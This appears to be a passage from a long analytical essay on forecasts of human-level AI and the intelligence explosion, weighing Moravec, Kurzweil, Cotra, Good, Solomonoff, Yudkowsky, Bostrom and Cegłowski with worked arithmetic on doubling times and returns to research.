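The commenter who remembered Joy's essay rejects the thesis for a different reason. He argues that *Wired* is a poor guide to the technology industry because its utopian talk was mostly for show. In his view, people in the business wanted to make as much money as possible, preferably by building a monopoly or selling shares to credulous investors. The investors were supposed to believe the utopian talk, but the insiders did not act on it. He thinks the same of Altman, whose conduct he finds consistent with plain self-interest.

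Money explains much of what Karpf attributes to faith. An investor who expects to sell shares at a profit will favour growth over earnings whatever he thinks about the future of technology, and a company that wants to avoid regulation will call legislators slow. In Chetan Murthy's account, Uber planned to drive out its competitors and raise fares, which did not require a belief in Moore's law. Karpf himself leans towards such explanations when he tells Hendrix that technology executives began talking about the future again because they were tired of being blamed for the present.

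The explanation fits the Extropians badly, since they argued about superintelligence for years when there was no money in it. The commenter also weakens his own case by recalling how much Joy's warning shook people in the industry, because insiders who thought the story was a sales pitch would have had no reason to be shocked. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people outside the companies often saw human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursued it as "an entirely serious goal".

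Self-interest can explain why companies repeat the idea and why investors pay for it, but people had to find it credible before anyone could profit from it. A commenter who signs as DCA suggests it was credible because Silicon Valley had benefited from three separate revolutions, in chips, magnetic storage and optical fibre, a run of luck that he thinks has no parallel in the history of technology. Another reader of the essay observed that computing and telecommunications advanced faster than anything else while the economy as a whole improved slowly. A programmer who generalized from his own working life would therefore have overestimated the pace of progress elsewhere.

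### How many people hold the belief

None of this shows how common the belief is. Karpf read what a magazine's editors chose to print, and Murthy was reporting how people around him talk. Programmers far outnumber the readers of *Wired* or LessWrong, and most of them work on software such as payroll systems and websites, which doesn't depend on whether machines will one day improve themselves. A programmer may also accept only part of the belief, for instance by expecting chips to keep improving but never to make a machine intelligent. A poll about "exponential progress" alone would count that person as a believer.

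There are better figures for AI researchers. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents about a version of the intelligence explosion in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Slightly more than half of those who answered gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct, but fewer than a third thought it likely.

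So the idea is respectable among researchers but far from a consensus. Respondents also had to assume that machines already do nearly all the research, so they could agree with the argument and still expect such machines to be a century away. They answered before the rapid gains of 2025 and 2026.

Public letters reveal less than surveys, because the signatories select themselves. In May 2023 many prominent AI researchers signed a statement warning of human extinction, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited it as the judgement of the scientists and experts who had developed the technology. *Making AI Inevitable* objects that he glossed over deep divisions among researchers, including over whether human-level AI would transform society at all.

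The same caution applies to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that over 1,100 employees of AI firms signed in July 2026. In San Francisco, to "pace the frontier" means to deliberately slow or pause AI progress, usually for fear that recursive self-improvement will set off an intelligence explosion. The signatures make it hard to argue that only people outside the industry have this concern. But they don't show what share of employees agrees, and a person could want slower progress because of cyberattacks or lost jobs without expecting an explosion.

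By the autumn of 2026, almost every discussion of AI safety that Noah Smith of the blog Noahpinion heard in that city, or read on technology blogs, centred on an intelligence explosion. He had come to doubt that this was the right thing to discuss, and had recently published a guest post by the technologist Ramez Naam, who argued that no explosion was imminent. Naam used data from OpenAI to answer the question that Hanson had put to the Extropians in 1998.

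## From faster chips to human-level machines

Moore's law is about transistors, so predicting when a machine will match a person also requires an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil each made such an estimate. They then extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict when an ordinary buyer could afford that much.

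### Two estimates of the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina is connected to the brain by about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. He expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

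Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

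In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. He assumed that brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, which made the date about six years earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the same approach in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and argued that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

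### Why a thousandfold error seemed harmless

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's, and nobody could say which was closer. Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by relatively few years. A thousandfold underestimate is about ten doublings, which would add about ten years if the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every year, or twenty if it doubles every two years.

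According to Moravec, $1,000 bought a million instructions a second in 1990. Getting 10¹⁴ for the same price requires a hundred-million-fold improvement, or 26.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that takes 40 years, until 2030. The table gives the date for other assumptions. Its highest figure, 10¹⁹, comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix in which Kurzweil estimated the computation needed to simulate every neuron and connection in detail. He thought 10¹⁶ would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does.

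| Calculations a second to match a brain | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 2030 | 2043 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2040 | 2056 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2033 | 2055 | 2076 |

Kurzweil was right that the estimate of the brain's computing power has little effect on the predicted date of human-level machines. Raising the estimate a thousandfold, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹, delays that date by only ten to twenty years. The doubling time matters more, because an error in it affects every doubling. Lengthening it from one year to two delays the date by 26 to 43 years.

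The predicted date also depends on who pays for the computer. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts how his forecasts changed. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at a trillion operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect enough chips to match it in about ten years. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* still suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the mid-1980s he had given up on a large public project and was waiting for a $10,000 computer, which he expected in 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he settled on a $1,000 computer by about 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power had risen a hundredfold, which is fewer than seven doublings, but his date had slipped by more than forty years, mostly because he had lowered his estimate of what anyone would spend.

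### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. Under his law of accelerating returns, each technology helps to build the next, and successful technologies attract money, which speeds up growth further.

Kurzweil's best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions a second each delivered per $1,000. On a logarithmic scale his line curved upwards, so the growth was faster than exponential. Moravec's chart of 150 machines curved upwards too. Kurzweil found that the figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000. The growth had continued through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so he expected a sixth to take over when Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen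 by 2019.

Kurzweil also pointed to memory, communications and DNA sequencing, and to a list of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, that came at ever shorter intervals. The list is much weaker evidence than the chart, because he chose what counted as a milestone. He concluded that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That figure follows if each decade is counted at its final rate, which is twice the year-2000 rate for the first decade and 1,024 times for the tenth. But progress has no unit, so nobody could have measured the doubling.

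He put the law into equations as well. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the knowledge of how to build computers. The appendix assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Knowledge then grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the doubling time itself shrinks.

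These equations describe the law but don't give much reason to believe it. Anything that grows at a rate proportional to its own size grows exponentially, so the assumptions already contain the conclusion. If knowledge grew only with the square root of computing power, for example because discoveries became harder to make, computing power would grow as the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* works through cases where the feedback is stronger than proportional, but none where it is weaker.

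The doubling time seems to have stopped shrinking soon after Kurzweil drew his chart. In 1999 he predicted that a computer costing a few thousand dollars would perform 20 million billion calculations a second by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) found that an Apple iMac Pro costing over $10,000 performed about 11 trillion, less than a thousandth of that. Comparing that machine with Moravec's price for 1990 gives a doubling time of about a year and a half. The comparison is rough because it mixes different kinds of operation, but the result is close to the 1.5 years that Our World in Data gives for 1975 to 2009.

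### The missing software

Human-level machines need software as well as fast hardware, which Kurzweil called "necessary but not sufficient". In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY* he acknowledged that the software was the more controversial part. He found copying the brain the most compelling plan. He argued that scanners were improving exponentially, and that by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from close up.

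Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thought his colleagues were ignoring how bad software was. *ONE HALF A MANIFESTO* (Lanier, 2000) rejected the belief that Moore's law would improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed. Lanier described a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Ten years earlier, indexing had taken about an hour. His new laptop was far faster in every respect, but he had to leave the program running overnight.

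Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome several problems in computing "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". The work often grows faster than the data. If doubling the number of files quadruples the work, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about 32 times as many files in the same time. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and the capacity of Lanier's disk had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it. Large programs are also brittle. They fill up with old code that new code has to fit, and small incompatibilities can break them.

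Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a related objection in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level software requires understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought human-level AI unlikely by 2045, partly because brain science would have to speed up enormously but was more likely to slow down because of a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

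In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and had not answered the arguments in his 2005 book. But even the 2001 essay contains a reply to the complexity brake. Kurzweil estimated that the human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and that about 100 million bytes, then roughly the size of Microsoft Word, would describe the brain's initial design. He argued that the rest of the brain's complexity comes from repeated patterns and from experience, so engineers would not have to understand every connection separately.

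A short description can still be very hard to decipher, and genes produce a brain only through the chemistry of a growing body. The argument is more convincing as a case for machines that learn. If experience supplies most of the detail, an engineer can write a fairly short learning program and let examples supply the rest. Kurzweil also mentioned this possibility, and imagined computers reading all the world's books and magazines.

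### What deep learning changed

Deep learning trains large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce its errors on examples. Programmers write the training procedure, but they don't write rules for recognizing a face or finishing a sentence. With more computing power, they can use much the same procedure to train a larger network on more examples. Faster hardware could therefore produce better software without anyone first understanding how the brain does the same job. This is much closer to what Moravec expected than to what Lanier expected.

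Moravec had argued for decades that AI was short of computing power. John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the field's founders, maintained that existing computers were fast enough and that researchers needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second because researchers were working on ever cheaper machines. After 1990, he said, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs that read text and recognized speech soon began to work well. Many of them learned from examples. Lanier had conceded that speech recognition and translation were getting better, though he treated them as exceptions.

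But the brain calculation left out training. It estimated how fast a machine must run once it is trained. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ operations, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Moravec's $1,000 computer, with the power of a human brain, would have needed about 32 years to perform that many.

Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, and then copy the results. But he based his date for human-level machines on the price of the smaller computer. He doubted that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when there were already plenty of real ones. AI companies have since built giant data centres for training. This made sense because a company pays for the training once and can then run copies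 of the model for millions of customers.

Capable AI systems appeared in the 2020s, the decade in which Moravec expected the hardware, but this only partly supports his method because two of his errors offset each other. Training took far more computing than he had counted, which should have delayed the systems, but companies spent far more than he had expected, which brought them forward.

### Kurzweil's dated predictions

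Kurzweil also published long lists of dated predictions that other people could check. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 of the predictions for 2019 that he had made in 1999, though not every volunteer graded all 105. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they judged 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide about the rest. His predictions for 2009 had done considerably better.

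Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions were about virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images sent straight to the eyes, and a convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available. Faster chips make such products easier to build, but someone still has to solve problems of optics and comfort that have little to do with transistors, and people have to want the products.

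The percentages depend on how strictly the graders interpret Kurzweil's predictions. A commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil*, which scored the predictions for 2009, points out that charitable readers will call a vague prediction basically true when others won't. Many of the predictions also made several claims, and a grader who requires all of them to hold will give a much lower score. One person who graded the earlier set thought Kurzweil had overestimated the changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software, which is the opposite of what Lanier's objection would predict.

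Kurzweil's most important predictions are still open. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year when an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and 2045 for the singularity. His poor score on predictions for 2019 is a reason not to trust these dates just because he gave them. It is weaker evidence that the 2029 date is wrong, since a person can be wrong about artificial touch and right about AI.

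### Cotra's forecast of 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published "Bio Anchors", a forecast that corrected the main omission in the older calculations. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI and when someone could afford it, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better training methods.

Nobody knew how much computing the training would take, so Cotra averaged several guesses, which she called anchors. Some started from the human brain and varied in how far ahead the AI would need to plan. Another was based on the total computing done by every animal brain during evolution. The forecast centred on the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate forward to 2040, and Alexander wrote in February 2026 that it was probably earlier still by then. He considered her original date no longer plausible.

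Alexander attributes most of the error to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecast, and a later version of it by Tom Davidson, with data from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 3. Together with smaller errors, this meant that the effective amount of computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. At those rates, five years of growth would multiply it by about 140,000 instead of about 600.

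Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI. Later research found that progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on the task, and that it is faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to improve.

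The measured rate of improvement in training methods also counts against Lanier. Training methods improved much faster than chips, which improve about 1.4-fold a year if their transistor counts double every two years. But this progress didn't follow automatically from Moore's law, and Lanier was right that faster hardware would need intellectual achievements to go with it.

Critics had also attacked the anchors, but Alexander thinks the choice of anchors hardly affected the date. The forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans hours or days ahead. Kurzweil had made the same argument about his own estimate of the brain's computing power, and faster growth makes it stronger. When effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by only about three years. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence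 of Bio Anchors*, a response to his essay, argues that estimating the computing needed for human-level AI is still the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on more basic grounds, because he expected researchers to discover a new method that would make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that nothing so drastic had happened by early 2026, but he credits Yudkowsky with seeing that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s, whether through existing methods or new ones. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized the model for using single values for quantities as uncertain as the rate of algorithmic progress. As a result, the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely.

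When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030. Alexander observes that this matches current opinion, but the agreement is weak confirmation because current opinion draws on the same rapid growth. Epoch could measure how fast effective computing was growing, but the amount a human-level machine needs can't be measured until someone has built one.

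## From human-level machines to machines that design better machines

A machine that matched people at intellectual work would not yet be a superintelligence. The usual argument about what would happen next comes from I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He argued that such machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess how those would work.

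Good gave no figures for how long each redesign would take or how much better each new machine would be. If every machine needed twice as long as the previous one to design its successor, the sequence could go on forever without resembling an explosion. Several later writers tried to supply these figures.

### Solomonoff's machine researchers

Ray Solomonoff, who studied how machines can learn from examples, was the first of them. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he imagined machines about as capable as human computer scientists. Training the first would cost a great deal, but copying its memory into another machine would cost very little. He guessed that in 1985 the hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, enough to equal the whole computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they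 would cost about $100 million forty years later.

From then on, the machines' own research would push the price down faster. Solomonoff described this with two equations. In them, c is the size of the research community compared with its size at the start, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R measures yearly spending on new machines:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Under the first equation, a given budget adds more researchers when computing is cheap. Under the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that the original community would halve the price in four years, so a community twice as large would halve it in two. Each quantity speeds up the growth of the other, and the solution reaches infinity on a definite date. With a budget of $10 million a year, that date comes about 11 years after the start. With ten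 times the budget it comes in less than five years, and with a tenth of the budget it comes in about 21 years.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down. He still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, enough to produce a century's worth of discoveries in a single year. He worried about the assumption that prices would keep falling. They had fallen in the past because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies nobody had discovered yet, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

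### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky considered faster machines rather than more of them. In his essay "Staring into the Singularity", he asks what happens if computing speed doubles every two years and computer programs do the research. Papworth (2005) quotes the essay's opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

Suppose the programs start out exactly as fast as human researchers. They spend two years designing chips that are twice as fast, and then they move onto those chips. The next doubling also takes two years of thinking, but the programs now think twice as fast, so it takes one calendar year. The times then keep halving, as in Ord's example of hyperbolic growth:

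2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. The tenth doubling ends about a day and a half before the four years are up. The machines are then 1,024 times as fast as people, and infinitely many more doublings follow in the time that remains.

Yudkowsky put this argument to the Extropians' mailing list in November 1996. Robin Hanson replied briefly in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996) that computer power is not the same as smartness. He also asked for a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two "subjective" years, meaning years of work as the machines experience them.

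Another subscriber's reply (1996) answered the first objection by noting that the machines in the example already match people, so they need only more speed. In the same discussion, Eugene Leitl (1996) argued that computer power was no longer doubling every two years, because memory speed was hardly rising. But computing capacity kept doubling at least that fast until 2009.

Hanson's second objection was hard to answer. Transistor counts doubled every two calendar years, but the industry hired more researchers and spent more on each generation of chips, so the record doesn't show that each doubling took the same amount of research. Yudkowsky conceded much of this two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998). He wrote that he had meant the example to illustrate feedback and that it did not describe a plausible situation, partly because nothing justified an endless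 series of doublings at the same rate.

### When each doubling takes more work

Suppose that each doubling takes f times as much research as the one before. If the first step is number 0, step n requires fⁿ times as much work as the first, but the machines doing it run 2ⁿ times as fast. It therefore takes

2 × fⁿ/2ⁿ = 2(f/2)ⁿ years.

When f is less than 2, each step is shorter than the last, and all the steps together take 4/(2 − f) years. When f is exactly 2, the work grows as fast as the machines' speed, so every step takes two years and their speed grows exponentially. When f is more than 2, the machines keep getting faster, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

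The table also gives r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles.

| f | r | Years for the first five doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 4 years |
| 1.41 | 2 | 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71, 0.5 | 6.8 years |
| 1.8 | 1.18 | 2, 1.8, 1.62, 1.46, 1.31 | 20 years |
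| 2 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | no finite time |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | no finite time |

f and r are related by f = 2^(1/r), so the threshold f = 2 is the same as r = 1. To derive this, let T be the total research effort so far. If doubling the total effort doubles performance r times, then doubling performance once takes 1/r doublings of the total, which multiplies the total by m = 2^(1/r). The next doubling of performance takes mT − T of further effort, and the one after it takes m²T − mT, which is m times as much, so f = m.

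Yudkowsky's example has f = 1, so r is infinite. Solomonoff's second equation contains the same assumption, since each halving of the price takes the same number of researcher-years. A more realistic f could still allow an explosion. At f = 1.41 the series takes less than seven years instead of four. But the time increases steeply as f approaches 2, and at f = 4 the tenth doubling would finish after about 2,000 years.

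In principle, we can estimate f from the history of chips. Human brains don't get faster, so if doublings came at regular intervals, the research effort per doubling must have grown by the factor f each time. If each doubling took 41 per cent more research than the last, f would be 1.41. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observes that Intel's spending and researcher-hours grew exponentially but more slowly than the performance of its processors, which would put f between 1 and 2.

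Yudkowsky also recalls questioning Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which Moore's law continued at its usual rate even after $1,000 bought a computer a billion times as powerful as a human brain. He asked why such machines would still need as long as human engineers to double the speed of a chip. Kurzweil answered on the spot that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the machines' ability to improve them. This amounts to saying that f is 2. Yudkowsky replies that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as machines took over the research.

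No such coincidence is necessary if the difficulty had been rising all along and growing research budgets had hidden it. But Kurzweil's answer still requires f to be almost exactly 2, because any other value would bend the curve up or down. Someone who believes that machines will do the research should therefore usually expect the Moore's law trend to break rather than continue.

A temporary obstacle would delay progress less if the researchers ran faster than people. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a ten-year stall in chip-making followed by a breakthrough. If the researchers already run 64 times as fast as people, they get through those ten years of work in about eight weeks.

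### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of superhuman machine. A mind like ours running at high speed would have "weak superhumanity", while one with "strong superhumanity" would think in better ways. Vinge considers the second more important, since a dog's mind might never reach one human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. Animals mostly adapt through natural selection, which tests each design in the real world, but people can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to make the future as different from the human past as people are from animals.

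He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. In that scenario, chips would stop improving in the early 2000s because they had become too complex for people to automate their design. The difficulty of designing chips would have risen faster than the design tools improved. Processor speeds did stall around 2005, but the cause was heat.

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers called the first process a "speed explosion" and reserved "intelligence explosion" for the second. The intelligence explosion depends on his proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky quotes. It holds that if a system's intelligence rises by some amount, the intelligence of the systems it can design rises by the same amount. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, ten generations multiply intelligence by 2.6 and a hundred multiply it by almost 14,000. But if the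 gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many generations follow. Good's argument shows only that each machine can improve on the last, which is true in both cases. Chalmers's thesis concerns the size of the steps, not how long they take.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. Once a system does most of the work on itself, that effort and skill grow with its intelligence, and an explosion follows unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast. This framework covers better programs as well as faster chips, but Bostrom had no measurements of recalcitrance for a machine that nobody had built. *Modeling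 intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* finds the historical evidence ambiguous. The falling price of chips may suggest that improvement gets easier, but production was also growing exponentially, and in many kinds of optimization the returns diminish as the work goes on.

Measuring intelligence is another problem. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) questions the intelligence explosion because chess programs gained Elo points at only a linear rate for over 30 years, while their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms grew exponentially. Ord pointed out that this progress is linear only because the Elo scale is logarithmic. In any case, the relevant measure for an explosion is how much faster a somewhat more intelligent machine does research. Playing strength doesn't measure this, because chess programs don't design chess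 programs.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. People have only about four times as much brain cortex as chimpanzees, but they can do far more than four times as much. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans also didn't take ten times as long as getting from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that much of the gain came from language. Once people could pass on what they knew, knowledge accumulated over generations, and a species can acquire that ability only once. He doubts that humans have crossed every such threshold. Machines, for example, could copy complete skills to one another, which people can't do. Further large gains are therefore possible, but we can't tell from one evolutionary history how many there are or how hard they are to reach.

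### Why a self-improving compiler stops improving

Programmers already work with programs that operate on themselves. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile its own code. An optimizing compiler also makes the translated program run faster without changing what the program does, so it can speed itself up. Someone who has used a compiler this way will not find a self-improving machine a strange idea.

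Compilers can optimize their own code, but this doesn't lead to explosive improvement. Suppose a compiler that makes programs 20 per cent faster compiles itself. The new compiler runs faster but applies the same optimizations, so using it to compile itself again produces the same program. A compiler that normally runs out of time before trying every optimization would do slightly better, because it could try more of them. If 20 per cent more speed produced 20 per cent more improvement, the total gain would rise from 20 per cent to 24, then to 24.8, and would never pass 25.

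*Sustained Strong Recursion* compares the compiler to a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. His income rises only once. If an investor holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests four fifths of the interest, his holdings grow by 4 per cent a year. The compiler's gain in speed is like the interest the first man spends, because it doesn't help the compiler find new tricks.

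In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky illustrates self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, as the compiler's improvements do. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of only 1.0006, yet the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, growing 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before he shut it down. Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy. The example explains why a program can improve itself a little without coming near an explosion.

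Something similar happened to Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that applied rules of thumb to problems and could revise those rules. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that it had succeeded in several fields, but Lenat had not been able to get it to devise good rules for improving itself.

People who say that computers already help to design computers may be making the same mistake. Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018. He noted that he didn't work at Intel, but guessed that the time for transistor counts to double, which he put at eighteen months, would change by about a month in either case. If so, faster computers were contributing very little to the design of faster computers. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered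 that Intel would connect many old machines, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods might be a problem.

The result is very different if the engineers run on the chips. Giving them hardware from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. Hanson, who was then debating the subject with Yudkowsky, called the model "extremely stark" because it left out parts that even simple economic growth models usually include. Yudkowsky agreed that it was unrealistic and defended it only as an illustration of strong feedback.

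Programmers also have experience that points the other way. *The Curve of Capability*, a post on LessWrong, argues that someone can write a noticeably better program in two days than in one, or in two years than in one. If each noticeable improvement takes as much work as all the work before it, the total effort doubles at each step, so f is 2. This is only an impression, and a noticeable improvement is not the same as a doubling of speed, but it comes from the same programming experience that makes self-improving programs seem natural.

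### Cegłowski's objections

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski lists six premises behind Bostrom's argument. Four are about what is possible: minds exist, they arise from ordinary physics, much more capable ones could exist, and computers can still get far better. He aims most of his objections at the other two, that an artificial mind would work at electronic speed and that it would start improving itself.

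A brain surgeon can't become the greatest surgeon in history by repeatedly operating on the part of their own brain that is good at surgery. Brains are too interconnected for that, and Cegłowski thinks neural networks are too. He argues that a trained network has no single part to keep adjusting, so the only way to improve it is to train it again on more data.

This is a good objection to stories in which a program rewrites itself over a weekend, but it is less effective against a machine that does the work of an AI researcher. Human researchers mostly invent a better training method and use it to train a new network, rather than adjusting the parts of a trained one, and a machine could do the same. Cegłowski also underestimated how much there was to gain from better methods, as Cotra later did. But if every improvement requires a new training run, the machines have to wait for each run to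 finish, and they need a great many chips.

In his argument from childhood, Cegłowski says that intelligent creatures need years of contact with the world. The world moves at its own pace, and the first AI would have only people to talk to. More intelligent animals have longer childhoods, so he suggests that people might have to look after a young superintelligence for decades. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from text that people have already written, which a computer can process far faster than a child could read it. Solomonoff's point about copying also applies, since only the first machine needs the education. The objection still holds for knowledge that nobody has written down, which a machine would have to get by trying things.

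He also doubts that an intelligent machine would necessarily want to improve itself, and gives the example of a brilliant roommate who spent his time playing *World of Warcraft*. The machine may not want to, but the argument doesn't depend on that. AI companies want better AI, and they can assign a machine to produce it, as they assign employees who have no personal wish to be surpassed.

Cegłowski's best objection is that ability belongs to societies more than to individual minds. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip again. A lone machine that outgrew human civilization in a weekend would have to replace all the firms that the chip industry depends on, which no single designer could do.

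But a company's AI would have learned from the written record of that civilization, and it could buy chips from the same suppliers as everyone else. It could also work with other machines. Solomonoff imagined ten thousand machine researchers, and in an afterthought to his paper he argued that they would cooperate better than people do, because human scientists can share ideas only through the narrow channel of speech, while the parts of a large machine could access everything in each other's memory.

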